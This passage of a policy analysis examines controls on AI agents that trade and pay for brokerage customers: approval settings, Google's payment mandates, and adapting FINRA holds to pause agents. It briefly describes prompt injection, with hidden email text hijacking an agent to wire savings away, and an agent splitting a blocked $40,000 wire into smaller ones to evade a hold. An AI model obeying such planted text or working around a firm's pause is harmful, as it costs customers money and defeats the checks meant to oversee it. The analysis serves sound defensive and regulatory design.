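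Whether the customer sees the order before it is placed depends on her instructions and settings. If she has told an outside agent to act without asking, it can place the trade without her confirmation. For the built-in agents, Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes a "trade approvals" setting that is on by default, but Roberts describes it as opt-in. The difference matters because many people never change default settings.

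Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees who tested the built-in agent before its release, an agent with approvals off could trade on a schedule, as often as once a minute, until the employee paused or deleted the task. Pausing the agent stopped new orders but did not cancel any that Robinhood had already received. The terms for customers may differ, but any off switch can be too late to stop a trade, since a stock order can go through in less than a second.

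Robinhood notifies the customer of each trade and lets her disconnect the agent at any time, but leaves her to monitor the agent herself. The company says it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents, and that she assumes all risk for their orders.

Robinhood also offers a credit card for agents, and purchases on it do send money outside the firm. The Paypers' *Robinhood launches agentic trading and credit card* describes a virtual card, separate from the customer's main card, with a monthly spending limit. Customers can choose to approve every purchase, but this is optional.

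### Signed permission under Google's protocol

A shop that receives an order from an agent can't easily tell whether the customer agreed to the purchase. To deal with this, Google published the Agent Payments Protocol in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard and American Express. The protocol uses "mandates", digital records of what the customer has authorized. Each carries a cryptographic signature, a code that shows who signed the record and whether anyone has altered it since.

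In the version Google first published, a purchase with the customer present works like this:

1. She asks her agent for running shoes, and the agent records the request in an "intent mandate".
2. The agent finds a pair, and the shop commits to the exact item and price.
3. She looks at the order and approves it by signing a "cart mandate".
4. A "payment mandate" tells the card network and her bank that an agent took part and whether she was present.

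If the user won't be there to approve the purchase, she signs a more detailed intent mandate in advance. It might allow the agent to buy two concert tickets at up to $150 each as soon as they go on sale. When the conditions are met, the agent creates the cart mandate itself and pays without asking her again.

The signatures should make disputes much easier to settle. If the agent pays $400 for a ticket, the customer can prove that she allowed only $150. But a signature shows only that she agreed, and a customer who believes a scammer will sign whatever he asks. In the second case she also never sees the final order, so the agent could buy two $150 tickets with a blocked view without breaking any condition she thought to write down.

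The protocol lets the shop, the card issuer and others challenge a doubtful payment, for example by asking the customer to confirm her identity. She can therefore still be brought into a purchase that began without her, but only if one of them notices something wrong.

### Four kinds of check

These arrangements combine four checks, which differ mainly in when a person makes a decision:

| Check | When a person decides | Where it is in use |
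|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | Once, in advance | Robinhood, Coinbase |
| Approval before every action | Each time | Robinhood, if the customer leaves or turns it on; Google's protocol when the customer is present |
| Pause triggered by suspicion | Only when something looks wrong | Possible under Google's protocol; Robinhood describes none specific to agents |
| Review afterward | After the trade or payment | Robinhood |

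A spending limit is easy to set up and doesn't depend on anyone's attention. If the firm's systems enforce it, it works even when the agent misunderstands its instructions. But a limit on each trade doesn't cap the total. If the customer with $5,000 sets a limit of $500 a trade and her agent trades once a minute, the agent could invest the whole account in ten minutes without breaking the limit.

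She can sometimes lose more than the amount in the account. Robinhood warns that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment, and Finder reports that the company added options to its service for agents soon after the launch. A firm that wants to cap losses at the deposit has to forbid such trades and borrowing in the agent's account.

Approval before every action lets the customer catch a purchase that is within her limit but not what she wanted, but it takes the most time. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, has argued for a narrower version in which a human stays involved when money leaves an account, according to IBTimes UK. This focuses human review where mistakes are hardest to reverse and leaves the agent free to move money between investments.

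A pause triggered by suspicion requires a person's time only when something looks wrong, as with a brokerage hold. Someone must watch for trouble and have the power to stop the action. Robinhood and Wells Fargo both disclaim a duty to monitor outside agents, so customers can't rely on either firm to watch for trouble. JPMorgan, Schwab and Citigroup instead ban every outside agent from moving money, however sensible the payment.

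A firm could still use its ordinary fraud controls to hold a suspicious payment made by an agent, but it would have to recognize the problem without the cues a broker gets from a frightened customer on the phone.

Reviewing an agent's actions afterward helps resolve disputes and find faults in the agent. When it launched the service, Robinhood (2026) said that if a trade or payment "looks off", its support team can compare what the customer asked the agent to do with what the agent did. Robinhood calls this "fraud detection", but a comparison made after the trade can't prevent the loss. Even if Robinhood finds that the agent ignored the customer's instructions, she may recover nothing, because she has accepted the risk of the agent's errors.

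### How people use approval prompts

An approval prompt protects the customer only if she reads it, and the best figures on this come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, asks users for permission before actions such as changing a file or running a command. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the requests may have been fine. Suppose an agent proposes 100 trades, five of which go against the customer's instructions, and she approves 93. The seven she refuses could include all five bad trades or none of them. To judge the approval prompts, a researcher would need to know which requests users should have refused.

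In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic also found that newer users of Claude Code let the tool approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when they saw a problem.

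These figures come from coding tasks and may not carry over to payments. A programmer can usually undo a bad change by restoring an earlier version of the file, so approving quickly is often sensible. A customer who approves a bad payment may never get the money back, which should make her more careful. But a programmer can often judge whether a proposed command makes sense, while many customers couldn't judge whether an options trade does.

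The shift to watching and interrupting agents is particularly hard to copy when they move money. A programmer can step in halfway through a long task, but a trade or card payment is over almost at once, so a customer who is watching will usually see it only after it has happened.

The number of prompts also affects how carefully a customer reads them. An agent that proposed a trade every minute would send 390 requests in a normal US stock trading day. A customer with a job couldn't consider each one properly and would probably approve them in bulk or turn the prompts off. If the agent needed approval only for trades above a certain size, or of a kind it hadn't made before, she would have fewer decisions to make and more reason to read each request.

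Anthropic has added a mode to Claude Code in which a model called a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look dangerous. This replaces most approval prompts with something closer to a check triggered by suspicion. It avoids relying on users who are tired of approving prompts, but safety then depends on how many dangerous actions the classifier misses.

Robinhood is in a good position to study how people behave when an agent is spending money. It could report what share of customers turn trade approvals off, how soon they do it, and how many proposed trades the other customers refuse. It could also compare a sample of approved trades with the customers' original instructions to see how many mistakes customers had approved.

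## Which features of brokerage holds carry over to AI agents?

Most features of a brokerage hold carry over to AI agents, including the trigger, the separate reviewer and a notice that is not sent to the suspect, but the long time limits and routine calls to relatives do not. A pause on an AI agent also needs a rule for what happens when nobody responds, which Rule 2165 lacks.

No author appears to have published this comparison, so critics haven't yet tested the analysis below. In the nearest proposal, a comment to FINRA, Moss asked for a rule to detect AI agents and either stop them from completing forms or limit how much they can automate. In the June letter from House Democrats to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) asked about guardrails such as funding limits, order-size limits, trade approvals and transaction logs, but their list doesn't include a pause triggered by suspicion.

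### Do the present rules reach an AI agent's order?

A hold under FINRA Rule 2165 doesn't depend on who or what sent the instruction, but the suspected wrong must count as financial exploitation, which is harder to settle. The first half of the definition covers "wrongful or unauthorized" taking or use of the customer's money, without specifying who does it. The second half covers acts "by a person" to gain control of the customer's property. In law, a person is normally a human being or an organization, so an AI agent acting on its own can't meet the second half, though a thief who uses one can.

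Proposed Rule 2166 is narrower in this respect. In the January draft, FINRA defined fraud as "a deceptive scheme perpetrated by a third party that targets a customer" and leads to a request based on false or misleading information. In the notice, FINRA discusses AI only as a tool for criminals, so it probably wasn't thinking about a customer's own AI agent when it wrote the definition.

Suppose first that a thief hijacks a 72-year-old customer's agent by hiding text in an email that tells it to wire him her savings. Michael Sentonas, president of the security company CrowdStrike, had such attacks in mind when he said "I think prompts are going to be the new malware", as InvestmentNews reports. Both rules fit this case. The thief is trying to take her money without authority, which is enough for Rule 2165 even though he deceived her software and not her. He is also a third party with a deceptive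 scheme, and FINRA intends the definition in Rule 2166 to be broad enough to cover account takeovers. Text planted on a public web page probably counts too, although a lawyer might object that it targets any agent that reads it and not a particular customer. Mass phishing emails don't pick their victims either, and it would be odd to exclude them.

Suppose the customer tells her agent to keep her savings in bond funds, and it puts $30,000 into options. Rule 2166 wouldn't apply because no third party has deceived anyone. Rule 2165 might apply if read literally, because this is an unauthorized use of a specified adult's money, but a firm would be unwise to rely on that reading. That wording comes from the rule's definition of exploitation, and the rest of the rule assumes that someone is doing the exploiting.

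The firm would also have to know what the customer had told the agent, because it can't reasonably believe that the agent exceeded instructions the firm has never seen. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, treats settling the scope of the agent's authority as a key first step, including what the agent can't do and the conditions under which it may act.

A brokerage firm's own terms may cause a further problem. Cahill's *A Ghost at the Table* (2026) notes that centralized crypto exchanges must hold the account owner responsible for anything that happens through the account, and Wells Fargo treats every payment by a customer's AI agent as authorized. A brokerage firm with similar terms would be telling FINRA that an order was unauthorized after telling the customer that she had authorized it. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, since someone with power of attorney can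 also bind the principal to a payment she never wanted, but few compliance officers would want to defend both.

Finally, suppose the agent has permission to pay her roofer but pays a different company with a similar name. Nobody has robbed or deceived her, and she allowed this kind of payment, so neither rule protects a firm that holds it.

| What went wrong | Can the firm use Rule 2165? (Customer 65 or older, or impaired) | Could it use Rule 2166 as drafted in January? (Any adult) |
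|---|---|---|
| A thief hijacked the AI agent | Yes | Probably |
| The AI agent exceeded its mandate | Arguably | No |
| The AI agent made an honest mistake | No | No |

When an order arrives, the firm seldom knows whether the agent was hijacked or made a mistake. The safe harbor requires only a reasonable belief, so a firm that holds a wire because it looks like a hijacker's work should still be protected if the agent turns out to have misread an invoice. But the firm has to suspect exploitation or fraud, and a general sense that the order looks wrong isn't enough.

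This gap matters less than it seems, because a customer can agree to pauses when she connects the agent, and FINRA's proposal doesn't affect such agreements. FINRA could also extend Rule 2166 to cover any automated agent's order that the firm reasonably believes the customer didn't authorize. Contracts would still cover honest mistakes within the agent's authority, and each customer could choose how much checking she wants.

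### Eight features compared

| Feature | Brokerage hold | Pause on an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Reasonable belief, without proof | The same, based on payee, amount and mandate |
| Reviewer | A supervisory, compliance or legal officer | The customer and an officer, never the same AI agent |
| Notice | Leaves out anyone the firm suspects | Uses a channel the AI agent can't read or answer |
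| Contact named in advance | Hears about every hold, with exceptions | Gets a call only if the customer is unreachable or seems deceived |
| Scope | The suspicious instruction | The suspicious action, or all the AI agent's actions after a likely hijacking |
| Deadline | Up to 55 business days | Hours, or two business days at most |
| Records | Request, grounds, notices and review | The same, plus the mandate and what the AI agent had read |
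| Protection for the firm | Safe harbor from three FINRA rules | Mostly contract |

A broker often becomes suspicious because of how a customer behaves, and an AI agent doesn't give those cues. But an agent can leave better evidence, because its log may show what the customer asked for and what the agent read before it acted. Robinhood offers to compare a customer's request with the agent's action after a trade has gone wrong. A firm that supplies its own agents could make the same comparison before releasing a wire. With an outside agent, the firm may see only the order. NASAA has asked FINRA for guidance on what counts as reasonable belief in ordinary cases, and firms would need that guidance even more when an agent places the order. Useful warning signs would include a first payment to a new payee, changed bank details, and an amount far outside the customer's history.

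Rule 2165 keeps the decision to place a hold away from the broker who took the call. It would be a similar mistake to ask an AI agent whether its own payment is sound, or to ask a second copy of the same model, because text that misled the first copy could mislead the second. Software can still select which payments need review. FINRA (2026) lists fraud-detection agents with "faster escalation protocols" among the types in its overview, and a person can decide the cases they escalate. The customer is often the best person to decide, since she knows what she asked for. But in a romance scam she can't see the problem, so the firm also needs an officer who can hold the payment even if she approves it.

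The firm has to notify the customer without going through her AI agent, just as it bypasses a nephew who is abusing a power of attorney. If the agent handles her email, it could reply "yes" to the firm's request for confirmation simply because she told it to deal with routine messages. The firm should therefore telephone her or ask for an approval that needs her fingerprint. FINRA's plan for longer holds already treats an automated acknowledgment from a government agency as no response, and firms should treat an automated reply from the customer's inbox the same way.

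The firm also has to decide what to send the AI agent after holding a payment. If it sends a "blocked" message, the agent may try to finish the task another way, for example by splitting a $40,000 wire into eight of $5,000. If it sends nothing, the agent may treat the payment as failed and submit it again. A "pending" status is probably best, as long as the firm also holds any further order to that payee.

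A trusted contact remains useful, but only as a fallback, because customers would soon tire of a system that called the contact about every misread invoice. The contact can't approve payments, so a customer who wants her son to do that while she is traveling would have to give him that power separately. The firm must not let the AI agent change the contact's phone number.

FINRA forbids a firm to freeze a whole account over one suspicious wire transfer. A hijacked AI agent justifies a wider pause, because any later order could also come from the hijacker. This disrupts the customer much less than an account freeze, because the firm can suspend the agent's access and still carry out her own orders and pay her regular bills. Linked trades need more care. Suppose an agent sells options that could produce a large loss, then orders a second trade to limit that loss. Pausing only the second trade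 would leave the customer worse off than pausing both or neither.

Existing recordkeeping needs little change. Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026) predicts that firms already treating AI logs as records will be among the best prepared for future regulation. For each pause, the firm should keep the customer's instructions to the agent and the material the agent had read. Where possible, it should use its own systems to establish the sequence of events, because the agent's account of why it acted may be wrong.

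Protecting customers is harder with AI agents because more companies are involved. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) points out that the developer, the trading platform and the user may each dispute responsibility for harm. The developer may be the first to notice that hidden text has hijacked hundreds of customers' agents, but only the brokerage firm can stop the wires. FINRA already lets a clearing firm, which holds the assets, place a hold "in reasonable reliance on" an introducing firm's report of suspected exploitation. A new rule or a contract could let brokerage firms rely on a developer's warning in the same way. FINRA also planned to open a center in 2026 to send firms intelligence on fraud in real time, which would be a natural way to deliver such warnings.

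### A $40,000 wire to a new payee

Suppose a 72-year-old retiree has an AI agent that manages her brokerage account and pays the bills she gets by email. The agent orders a $40,000 wire for kitchen work to a company it has never paid. Her largest previous wire was $2,500. She is having her kitchen redone, so the payment could be right. But a thief could have sent a false invoice, the agent could have read $4,000 as $40,000, or a scammer could have talked her into requesting the payment.

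The firm's software stops the wire at once because the payee is new and the amount is 16 times the customer's previous maximum. This automatic stop doesn't by itself count as a hold under Rule 2165, because only a person with an authorized title may place one. An officer should look at the wire within the hour and either release it or confirm the pause. If the officer suspects exploitation, she can make the pause a formal hold under the rule.

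The officer calls the retiree on the number she gave when she opened the account and asks whom she owes and how much. The officer doesn't mention the $40,000, because it is easy to say yes when asked to confirm an amount. If the answer is $4,000, the agent misread the invoice, and the officer cancels the wire so that the retiree can pay the right amount. If the answer is $40,000, the officer calls the contractor to check the bank details, using a phone number that didn't come from the invoice.

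If the officer hears someone prompting the retiree, she should treat this as an ordinary case of suspected exploitation, with the notices and longer time limits of Rule 2165. If nobody answers, she calls the retiree's daughter, who is the trusted contact. The daughter may know that her mother is in the hospital, or that the kitchen costs about $40,000, but she can't approve the wire.

If the officer has reached nobody by the end of Monday, the second business day after the order, the payment should be cancelled. When a Rule 2165 hold expires, by contrast, the instruction still stands. That makes some sense when a person entitled to give the instruction has given it, but here no person has confirmed the $40,000 payment. The retiree can order it again with one call, whereas PIABA warns that money is often gone for good once it has left the account.

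A calculation with invented figures supports this. Suppose a late payment would cost her $500 and she would recover none of the money if the wire is wrong. Canceling is cheaper on average if the chance that the wire is wrong is above about 1.2%. If a late payment would instead make the contractor walk off the job and keep a $10,000 deposit, the chance has to be above 20%. The officer should therefore check the invoice for a deadline and a penalty before she lets the payment lapse.

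Interactive Brokers, an online brokerage firm, already holds every order from an AI agent in a review tab until the customer approves it, so silence counts as a refusal, according to Finance Magnates' *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*. This is the wrong default for some trades. If the agent orders a sale to limit the loss on a falling stock, canceling it could cost more than going ahead, so customers should choose the default for trades when they set up the agent. Regular payments to known payees, such as a monthly bill from an assisted-living facility, should go through unless the firm has a specific reason to stop them.

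### A hundred flags a day

One officer can give a single $40,000 wire proper attention. Reviewing AI agents' actions this way is harder because they take a great many, and nearly all are harmless.

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose one firm's agents take 10,000 actions a day, 10 of which are harmful. A detector catches 90% of the harmful actions, or 9, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100. The firm has to review about 109 flagged actions, of which 9 are harmful, and it misses one harmful action. The table compares this detector with three alternatives.

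| What the firm does | Harmful actions flagged | Harmless actions flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 1% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Checks only payments to new payees | 7 | 19 | 27% |

The last row shows a hypothetical case in which 200 of the 10,000 actions are payments to new payees, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. The detector wrongly flags 10% of the harmless payments in this group, because a legitimate first payment looks more suspicious than a routine one. The firm catches two fewer harmful actions than in the first row but reviews about a quarter as many flags. That may be a good trade for a firm with few reviewers.

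At ten minutes each, 109 flags take about 18 hours a day to review, which is enough work for three people. With 300,000 actions a day and the same error rates, the firm would need nearly 70. Asking customers first would reduce this work. If the 10,000 actions came from 2,000 customers, each customer would get one question roughly every 18 days, compared with five a day if every action needed approval. But each would see a real problem only about once every seven months, and by then might be approving everything without reading it, so an officer should still call about large payments.

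Firms shouldn't copy Rule 2165's notice requirement, because with the same numbers, telling a trusted contact about every pause could mean calling 100 relatives a day about harmless payments. FINRA treats an unusually large number of holds as a reason to examine a firm. For AI agents, long delays to legitimate payments would be a better sign of abuse than a large number of pauses.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much money is at stake. Hicks and Loeffel, commenting on FINRA's proposals, argue that temporary friction "is preferable to the permanent loss of customer assets", which is true when the potential losses are large enough. If the nine harmful actions are $40,000 wires, stopping them saves $360,000, while 100 mistaken delays at $500 each cost $50,000. But if they are bad trades that would lose $400 each, stopping them saves $3,600, while 100 mistaken delays cost $5,000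 even at $50 each. A firm should reserve human review for large payments and leave small trades to automatic limits.

### The case against the analogy

A hold works only if the firm can intercept an action before it is complete. That is realistic for wires, but most of an AI agent's trades would be complete long before an officer could look at them. According to Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent*, brokerage firms are considering a different precedent, the kill switches and circuit breakers used in algorithmic trading. A kill switch stops all of a program's orders at once. A circuit breaker does so automatically, for example when losses reach a set level.

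Controls such as kill switches suit fast trading better than holds do. They also address harm from many small orders, which a firm could miss if it judged each instruction separately, as Rule 2165 requires. But a kill switch can't establish whether a $40,000 invoice is genuine, and the firm still needs to know whom to call. Holds are therefore a useful model for money leaving the account but a poor one for trades inside it, which may be most of what trading agents do.

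A second objection is that nobody has isolated the effect of holds even for people, so firms that used them for AI agents would be copying a largely untested design. This criticism is fair, but part of an AI version would be easier to test. A firm could run a detector over last year's agent orders to see which ones it would have flagged, without delaying any transactions. The firm would still need a live trial to learn whether customers give useful answers when it calls.

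The most serious objection to the comparison is that a brokerage hold overrides the wishes of the customer or her lawful representative, while pausing a hijacked AI agent does not. FINRA needed a safe harbor, an age threshold and time limits because refusing a customer's request is a serious step. If a thief has hijacked her agent, she never wanted the payment, and a pause gives the decision back to her, much like a text from a card company asking whether she made a purchase. On this view, most of Rule 2165's provisions are unnecessary for such a pause, and the "unjustified interference" that Yon fears from Rule 2166 is much less of a concern.

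Pausing an AI agent that has been hijacked or has made an honest mistake generally doesn't override the customer's choice. This is a good reason to let a firm pause an agent for a few hours on weaker evidence than it would need to hold a customer's own order for weeks. The argument is less convincing when a customer has turned approvals off because she doesn't want to be asked. If she understands the risks and has told the agent to trade while she sleeps, a pause does override her choice.

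The objection fails completely when a scammer has persuaded her to have the agent pay him, because the agent is then doing what she asked. A firm that wants to refuse the payment needs the same grounds as if she had phoned the order in to her broker.
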